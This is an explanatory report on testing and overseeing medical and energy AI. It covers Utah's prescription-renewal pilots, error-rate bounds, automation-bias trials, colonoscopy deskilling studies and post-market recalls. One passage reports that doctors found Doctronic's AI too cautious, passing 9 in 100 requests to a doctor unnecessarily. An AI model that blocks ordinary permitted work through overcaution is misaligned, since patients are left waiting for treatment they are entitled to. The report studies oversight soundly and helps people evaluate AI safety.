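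A stage tests a system only if the system can fail it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Legion's pilot does set pass marks. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

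Doctronic's first five months of results appeared in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the percentages, shown below as numbers per 100 requests.

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, but second doctor agreed | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 2 |
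| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 9 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The second doctor did not recheck the renewals that the first had approved, so counting either doctor's approval could only raise the rate, which rose to 97%. A rate of 91% would fail Legion's 98% test if the state measured agreement the same way. The sample was small and the doctors worked with Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review.

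State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about typical cases, but the severity of the disagreements matters more, because two doctors can disagree about a harmless detail while the AI misses a dangerous drug interaction. In an early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody had reported a serious incident, although outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit on purpose. The state did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

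### Objections from doctors

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. It argued that every prescription renewal needs a clinical decision, because a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. This answers the objection for the first stage but not for the last, when no doctor will see most renewals. The American College of Physicians opposes moving to that last stage until there is clear, independently validated evidence that it is safe and effective.

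The state later set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list. HealthDay reported that Nolla met the board before its own pilot began and that a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

### Error rates after each stage

Suppose a pilot finds no serious errors in *n* independent cases. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

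(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| End of stage | Cases reviewed | Upper limit on serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first stage | 100 | 3% |
| Nolla, second stage | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic, first stage | 250 | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, second stage | 1,250 | 0.24% |

Nolla estimates that 100,000 people in Utah have acne. If the AI treated all of them, an error rate of 0.6% would mean 600 serious errors, even though the pilot had found none. That rate may be tolerable if a serious error means a badly irritated face, but not for the blood thinners on Doctronic's list, where an error could cause a fatal bleed.

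The limits also apply only to the average case. Doctronic's 1,250 reviewed patients would average fewer than seven per drug across the 192 drugs. If six cases for one drug had no errors, the upper limit on that drug's error rate would still be 39%. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. That would be a much stronger test, but the agreement requires only 250 patients in total.

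Repeat renewals also weaken the evidence, because several renewals for one patient are not independent cases. Doctronic says many patients return for a second or third renewal. Earlier tests can add evidence if they resemble real use. Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before launch, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, but a test on stored photographs would not show whether patients take usable pictures or answer the questions honestly.

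### Missed errors and software changes

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the doctor notices every serious error. If the doctor notices only a share *r* of them, the limit becomes:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × *r*)

If the reviewing doctor catches only half of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate after 500 cases rises from 0.6% to 1.2%. Some errors may be almost impossible to catch this way. Doctronic's reviewers judge renewals using the information that the AI collected, so if the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, the record might look safe. Occasionally having a doctor interview the patient again would reveal such gaps.

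A doctor's review can also miss delayed harm. The doctor may confirm that a renewal looks reasonable and not learn that the patient developed kidney damage three months later. Utah requires Doctronic to report any harm it learns of, but a patient who is treated elsewhere may never tell the company.

Errors become harder to find in the last stage. If doctors check 10% of prescriptions and notice half of the errors they see, they find an average of one error for every 20 patients who receive a faulty prescription.

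A software change can make earlier results irrelevant. If a company updates its model after 300 clean cases, only the next 200 test the new version, and the upper limit on its error rate after 500 cases is 1.5% instead of 0.6%. This is likely to matter in Utah, where Doctronic's agreement describes regular updates. The company told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more renewals because doctors had found it too cautious. State officials had described that caution as a good sign. A less cautious version would approve cases that the old one passed to a doctor, and the earlier results provide the least evidence about those cases.

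Some of the existing evidence may still apply after a minor update. The company could run both versions on the earlier cases and have doctors examine every decision that changed. If the changes were substantial, it would be safer to return to the first stage.

Utah's stages also have no comparison group. Doctors make mistakes when renewing prescriptions too, and some patients run out of medicine while waiting. To learn whether the AI does better, the state could randomly offer some eligible patients the AI and others a timely review by a doctor, then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits.

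### Field pilots in energy

A grid operator cannot randomise a power system the way researchers randomise patients. Patients in a trial are mostly independent of each other, but power lines are connected, so an AI action in one area would also change the flows in the comparison area. A serious mistake could also cut off hospitals and homes whose owners never agreed to take part.

Even if there were enough separate grids, large blackouts are too rare for a trial. Suppose an AI tool halved the rate of major blackouts from one every 20 years to one every 40. If each year of operation counts as one patient in the sample-size formula, a trial would need more than 900 years of operation in each group to detect the difference.

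Utilities can run randomised trials on a smaller scale, for example by giving smart thermostats to a random half of the households that volunteer, or by testing a fault-finding tool on a random half of their local lines. These trials can measure common events, such as short local power cuts, but not the risk of a regional blackout.

For larger systems, utilities usually limit the possible damage instead. They can try a tool in one small area and keep the old equipment ready to take over. This contains mistakes, but a trial in one area cannot reveal problems that appear only when many companies use AI, such as the instability in RAND's simulated market. Utilities can also let the AI advise while staff keep control, as with California's outage assistant, or begin with tasks where an error has little effect.

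Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, combines the last two approaches. Its owner, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), chose Atomic Canyon's document-search tool, Neutron Enterprise. Utility Dive reported that it would be the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. The American Nuclear Society's *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* explains that nuclear plants must keep huge numbers of technical documents, often in several separate systems.

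Atomic Canyon trained the search software on 53 million pages of public documents from the US nuclear regulator, according to Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation's first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon*. The software turns sentences into numbers that represent their meaning, so a search can find relevant passages even if they use different words. The next planned step was to let it search and summarise the plant's own instructions and reports. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reported that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year looking for such information.

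A PG&E vice president called the tool a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker". Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup that he did not want AI running his nuclear plant at that time. The tool can still create hazards if a search returns an outdated procedure or a summary omits a warning. An engineer can catch these errors by opening the original document, but may stop doing so after hundreds of accurate summaries. Moving from search to summaries is therefore a new stage that needs its own tests.

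Executives at the plant and Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that the tool could eventually play a more direct part in operations. A good record as a search engine would be weak evidence for that step, because finding documents reliably does not show that the software can respond safely to a failing pump.

### The cost of delay

The main argument against long testing is that patients can also suffer while a useful tool waits for approval. One patient in the first Penda study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after seeing a clinician who did not have the AI. The silent copy of AI Consult had raised several red warnings about the patient's heart and lungs. Korom and colleagues judged that the death might have been preventable if the clinician had seen the warnings and acted on them.

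In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, in a country that screens a million women a year, delaying AI screening by a year would mean about 1,400 cancers found later or never, although nobody knows how many lives earlier treatment would save.

Doctronic makes a similar argument about medicines. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US result from patients not taking their medicine as prescribed, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. That would be about 37,500 deaths, but some of those patients cannot afford their medicine, and faster renewals would not help them. Long waits are easier to document. Nolla says the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days.

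The reply is that delaying a tool causes deaths only if the tool works in practice. An infant with low oxygen also died in the AI group of the first Penda study. The software had recommended oxygen, but its warnings were unreliable at that point and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the later trial, better notes and treatment plans did not clearly improve patients' health. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model before outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases at one hospital system.

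How long to test a tool depends on how uncertain its benefit is. Suppose a tool has a 70% chance of preventing ten deaths a year and a 30% chance of causing 20, and that nobody would notice the harm without a trial.

| Choice | Expected lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 10 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20) = 10 |
| Give it to half of patients for a year, then release it only if it works | 0.5 + 9 × 0.7 × 10 = 63.5 |

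The trial is far better here because it prevents nine years of unnoticed harm. If the chance of harm were only 1%, immediate release would save about 97 lives and the trial about 94. The two sides in Utah disagree mainly about which case is closer to reality. A trial may also add little delay if a company cannot train all its staff at once. For example, Penda's first study compared clinicians during a gradual introduction that Penda had planned anyway.

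Delay can also make power supplies less reliable. An image-reading tool might find a cracked utility pole before a storm brings it down, and an overworked operator might miss a fault that software would catch. Advice-only pilots reduce this harm, because staff can use good suggestions while the utility collects evidence. They do not work for AI that must act within milliseconds, since no operator could follow its advice in time. A utility can record what such a system would have done, but customers get no protection until the utility connects the system to the grid.

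## Experiments on the people who supervise AI

Many AI systems in hospitals and control rooms have a person as their last safeguard. A pathologist signs the biopsy report, and doctors in Utah review the AI's prescriptions. The German grid assistant GridCompanion has read-only access to other control-room software, according to VDE, so its mistakes affect the grid only if an operator acts on them. The value of this safeguard depends on how many errors the person catches:

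errors that get through = AI's error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI errs in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, so 0.8% of cases go wrong. If the reviewers come to trust the AI and catch only 30%, this rises to 1.4%, or 600 more uncaught errors in every 100,000 cases, although the software has not changed. Uncaught errors could increase even if the software improves. If an update cuts the AI's error rate to 1.5% but reviewers relax and their catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, 1.05% of cases go wrong, compared with 0.8% before the update.

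### The standard experiment

An AI system's natural errors are often too rare to study. At an error rate of 2%, a doctor would see an average of one error in every 50 cases. Researchers therefore usually mix deliberately wrong advice with correct advice and compare people's accuracy with each. Ideally, they also measure accuracy without advice, so they can tell whether wrong advice made people less accurate or merely failed to help them.

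Jabbour and colleagues had clinicians in 13 US states judge nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, including two without AI as a baseline, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that systematically biased AI advice made the clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also reduced accuracy to below the unaided level.

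### Physicians with faulty advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o if they wished. Half of the doctors could see the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers.

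| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3–19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0–26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the whole difference in reasoning scores came from the other three, the errors lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points. The effect of reading a faulty answer was probably larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

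The trial shows that the course did not make doctors immune to faulty AI advice, but it had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors given faulty advice did worse than they would have alone. An AI that is wrong half the time would also be unusually bad. The results could be too pessimistic, because the errors were serious and deliberate, or too optimistic, because doctors who notice one error may look harder for the next.

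### Mammograms and natural error rates

An earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested whether experience protects people from being misled by AI. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

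| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these percentages to ordinary practice, because no real AI system produced the suggestions. The comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, not between wrong suggestions and unaided reading.

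A more realistic test uses the errors the AI actually makes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the displayed AI prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). Pathologists became less accurate with AI in 32 readings, and 12 of these met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. That is one harmful adoption for every ten wrong predictions, a much milder effect than in the mammography study.

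Pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 90%. A pathologist who would have been wrong anyway loses no accuracy by agreeing with a wrong prediction, but the patient still gets the wrong diagnosis. Such errors are also rare, so even a trial with thousands of readings includes few of them.

### Colonoscopy without AI in Poland

These experiments measure how people respond to bad advice when they receive it. A slower hazard is that people lose skill and perform worse when the AI is off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. After introducing it, the centres switched it on or off depending on the examination date.

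The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds a cancer or at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

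Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. But their study was observational, and the number of examinations in it also rose, from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each inspection, but the researchers had no data on inspection times.

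The patients also changed. The second group had more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but was slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, although the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, so part of the fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

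If AI did cause the drop, some randomised trials may have overstated its benefit. During the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. A trial that began then would have shown a gain of about three percentage points from AI, even though the rate with AI was lower than the 28.4% recorded before its introduction.

### Attempts to repeat the finding

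Later studies have not confirmed the loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

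| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped only the less experienced doctors, and neither group did significantly worse after it was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after removal than before introduction (95% confidence interval, 24% lower to 12% higher). The corresponding Polish estimate, adjusted for age and sex, was a 31% reduction. A lasting loss of that size therefore seems unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors, although the two studies counted different types of growth.

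Both results could still be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days, while the last Norwegian phase came after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, is closer to the Polish situation because one hospital had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. It found no decline in detection without AI among 4,712 matched patients, but ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

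None of this is a strong reason to stop using the software. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals found that AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. The possible hazard is in examinations that doctors still do without the software, for example when the equipment fails.

### Bainbridge's argument about automation

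Engineers worried about lost skills long before modern AI. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then mostly watches the machine and takes over when something unusual happens, which is when the work is most difficult.

The first problem is that manual skills deteriorate without practice, and knowledge is harder to recall when it is rarely used. An operator who has spent years watching a machine may be effectively inexperienced when it fails. Bainbridge feared that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

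An operator taking over also needs to know what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over without warning doesn't have that time. The automatic controller may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it until it no longer could.

People are poorly suited to watching for failures. Vigilance studies had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Operators also cannot check each decision as it happens if the computer decides faster or weighs more information than a person can. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

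One of the paper's examples was electric power networks. Suppose an AI system has recommended the order of switching steps for five years and then fails during a storm. The operator, who has mostly been approving the system's plans, must now restore power by hand with damaged lines and incomplete data. An advisory tool keeps the operator more involved than full automation does, but Bainbridge warned that people who follow a computer's advice get little practice in working out the answer themselves.

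This argument draws on psychology and industrial experience, not measurements. It gives good reasons to expect a loss of skill, but does not establish how large the loss would be or how quickly it would appear in a grid control room.

### Experiments with control-room operators

There is little evidence from control rooms. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) studied people with expertise in power systems as they used a machine learning assistant in a simulation of contingency analysis, which involves checking the effects of possible grid failures. The researchers measured trust and workload and collected feedback. They aimed to help developers improve such tools quickly, rather than to estimate how often operators accept dangerous advice.

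In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant rather than a power grid. One group had an AI panel that named the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded and recommended a response, while the other group used ordinary on-screen procedures. The paper also cites a test of decision support for nuclear plants, but its 32 participants were graduate students. A test on students can show whether a display is confusing, but not whether years of using it would erode an operator's skills, because students have not yet developed those skills.

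Grid operators seem to have no equivalent of the Pakistani trial, with realistic scenarios, deliberately wrong advice and a comparison group. One obstacle is that each control room has few staff. Suppose 12 of them each face two wrong recommendations and together catch 60% of them. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 40% to 80%, and it would be wider if some staff were consistently better than others. At the illustrative 2% error rate, that interval would mean that between 0.4% and 1.2% of cases go wrong. Several grid operators would have to pool their staff to get a useful estimate.

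### Showing uncertainty

After the mammography study, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each AI output and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of this kind of display, in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases.

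Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they got an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers calculated by averaging the results from three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This trial is the best direct evidence for any of the remedies, but the physicians saw both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light may also work less well in practice, because the researchers deliberately put the errors into ChatGPT's advice and other models were unlikely to make the same ones. If several models make the same error on their own, the light could be green when the advice is wrong.

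### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Doctors diagnosed better either way than with conventional resources, so it isn't clear that the order matters much for ordinary advice. This result doesn't establish whether committing first protects against wrong advice.

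In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease unaided. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

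Much depended on whether the physician thought that at least one source supported the AI's answer.

| Situation | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

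Physicians decided on an answer before seeing the AI's, but they still abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show whether deciding first reduced the problem. It does show that citations help people accept good advice but can also make bad advice more convincing.

Physicians also failed to adopt correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where they needed it. A warning that only made them more sceptical might prevent some errors and cause others. Deciding first also takes extra work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. However, deciding first lets a hospital record both answers and count how often its doctors change from right to wrong.

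### Practice without AI and fewer alarms

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator if that wasn't feasible. Few experiments have directly tested how much practice people need to keep their skills when they work with AI. The Polish study suggests that regular work without AI may not be enough, because doctors there did 648 of the 1,382 later examinations (47%) without it and their detection rate still fell. If something else caused the fall, such as the busier schedule, the study provides little evidence about practice.

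Simulator training can include rare emergencies, whereas an operator who switches off the AI for an hour on a quiet afternoon practises only routine work. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should also cover general ways of solving problems.

There is also good reason to limit the number of alarms, but little direct testing of whether this reduces overreliance. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing lights would confuse operators, and Pedersen and colleagues noted that false markings on the colonoscopy screen could be exhausting. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more true cases, so the best setting depends on how staff respond.

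Suppose a sepsis alert flags 80% of true cases but raises so many false alarms that nurses act on only half of its alerts. They then respond to 40% of true cases. If a higher alert threshold flags only 60% of true cases but nurses act on 80% of the alerts, they respond to 48%. A hospital could compare the two thresholds by randomly assigning wards to them and measuring how quickly patients with sepsis receive treatment.

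## Injury reports, recalls and failures after release

Even a good trial can miss a rare failure that appears only after hospitals have used a device on many thousands of patients. Reports of such failures can reveal hazards that earlier tests missed, but they are much less useful for measuring how common a hazard is or proving that AI caused it.

### The TruDi surgical navigation system

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi's software. The device had been on the market for about three years. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, received reports of seven malfunctions and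 one injury in that time, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after the change.

According to these unconfirmed reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, TruDi had allegedly shown the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. Fluid from around the brain leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

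Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before the change. The patient who had surgery in 2023 also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology, and that her surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify these claims.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and any injury. It said the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong. Both lawsuits were ongoing when Reuters published its article.

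### Comparing TruDi before and after AI

Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 in roughly four years is 25 a year, or about nine times as many. But the number of reports depends on more than safety:

reports per year = operations per year × failures per operation × share of failures reported

The published figures are consistent with a ninefold increase in failures per operation, if use and reporting stayed the same. But reports would also increase ninefold with no change in the device's safety if surgeons used TruDi three times as often and hospitals became three times as likely to report a failure.

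A fair comparison would need the number of operations in each year, because a new product often has few users at first. Reporting habits also matter but are harder to measure. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and a lawsuit or news story may prompt people to report older cases.

Investigators would also need to know which software version each operation used, since some hospitals may have kept the old version after 2021. They would then have to find out which part of the system failed. The AI that Acclarent advertised identifies anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors involved the position of instruments, and either the AI or the rest of the navigation system might have caused them.

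Injuries may be a better measure than malfunctions, because hospitals are less likely to overlook them. But there was only one injury report in the three years before the change, and there were ten in the four years after. Even if use and reporting had stayed the same, these counts would be compatible with anything from almost no increase in the underlying rate to a more than 300-fold increase (95% confidence interval).

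The two strokes add little to the comparison. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so these cases cannot show whether other surgeons had similar problems. Surgeons can also injure an artery without AI. A better test would compare injuries per operation with those for a similar navigation system without AI over the same years.

Several similar reports of misplaced instruments are still enough to justify a laboratory investigation, in which engineers could run both software versions on the same scans and measure the position errors directly.

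### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a single report, because the manufacturer or regulator has decided that the product needs to be removed or corrected. The manufacturer may make the correction without taking the product back, for example by installing new software.

In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%), counting each recall notice once for every device it covered.

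| Cause given by the manufacturer | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis or measurement | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of authorisation. This was about twice the figure in an earlier study of all devices authorised by the same route, which does not require a new trial on patients. The earlier study covered 2008 to 2017, and Lee and colleagues did not match the AI devices with similar ones without AI.

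The 43% is the share of recalls that happened in a device's first year. The chance that an AI device would be recalled in its first year was only 3.4%. The share of recalls that happen early partly depends on how old the devices are. Suppose manufacturers recall 1% of a group of devices every year. If researchers follow the group for one year, all the recalls will be early, but if they follow it for five years, only about a fifth will be. Many AI devices are recent, so this effect could explain part of the difference from the older study.

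After accounting for the devices' different ages, Lee and colleagues also found that 3.4% had their first recall within one year, another 3.1% in the next two years, and 1.7% in the two years after that. First recalls therefore become less common with time. There are no equivalent figures for similar devices without AI, so this pattern may have little to do with AI.

Lee and colleagues suggest that early failures go undetected because the authorisation route does not require tests on patients. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. Another possibility is that these companies sell more units, so their customers have more chances to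 find a fault.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation. The share was 12.1% for products that combined software with equipment and 2.1% for software alone, so some of the recalls may concern a faulty scanner or sensor rather than the AI. Software companies may also fix errors through ordinary updates, which neither study would count unless the company called the update a recall.

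Ren and colleagues provide weaker support for the link with clinical evidence.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Missing information raised the recall rate by an estimated 39% after adjustment for other differences, but the 95% interval ran from a 16% decrease to a 252% increase. The researchers used a low threshold for reporting a link, a calculated probability of at least 80% that one existed.

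They also searched for the devices in US injury and malfunction reports and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The search relied on matching names and may have missed some records. Even so, a hospital that watched both sources could easily have missed about half of these devices. Of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them, 12 were recalled.

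### The US device report database

The FDA keeps reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report certain events, and doctors and patients can also send in reports. Counts of reports about AI devices vary widely because they cover different devices and years. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports about 36 of the 691 devices it covered. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025.

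Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory system that identifies microorganisms and a blood glucose meter with a phone app together accounted for 594 of them (63%). Babic and colleagues attribute more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but the four largest product categories in their table account for only 82%.

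A long list of reports does not prove that a product is dangerous. The database does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. The radiotherapy team in Würzburg could calculate one because it knew that its 126 irregularities came from 400 sessions. Babic and colleagues add that some manufacturers may have more reports only because they report more carefully.

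The official categories can also be misleading. Only two of the 943 reports recorded a death. Both concerned users of the glucose meter, and in both cases the family gave no indication that the meter was to blame. In another case, a heart scan wrongly appeared clear and the company reported an injury, but after investigating, it blamed a human analyst and not the software. By contrast, the only two reports about a system for monitoring patients remotely were filed as malfunctions, even though the system had failed each time to send an emergency alert to the right people, which could be fatal if it happened again.

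None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date. In 73%, there was no information on whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Without dates and places, an analyst cannot tell whether failures began after a software update or happened mostly at one hospital.

It is often unclear whether AI was involved. Of the 1,401 reports that Reuters found, at least 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern broken equipment, or AI errors that nobody recognised. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed these reports and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the other reports to problems with displaying data, but did not fully explain each case, so outsiders cannot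 check its conclusion.

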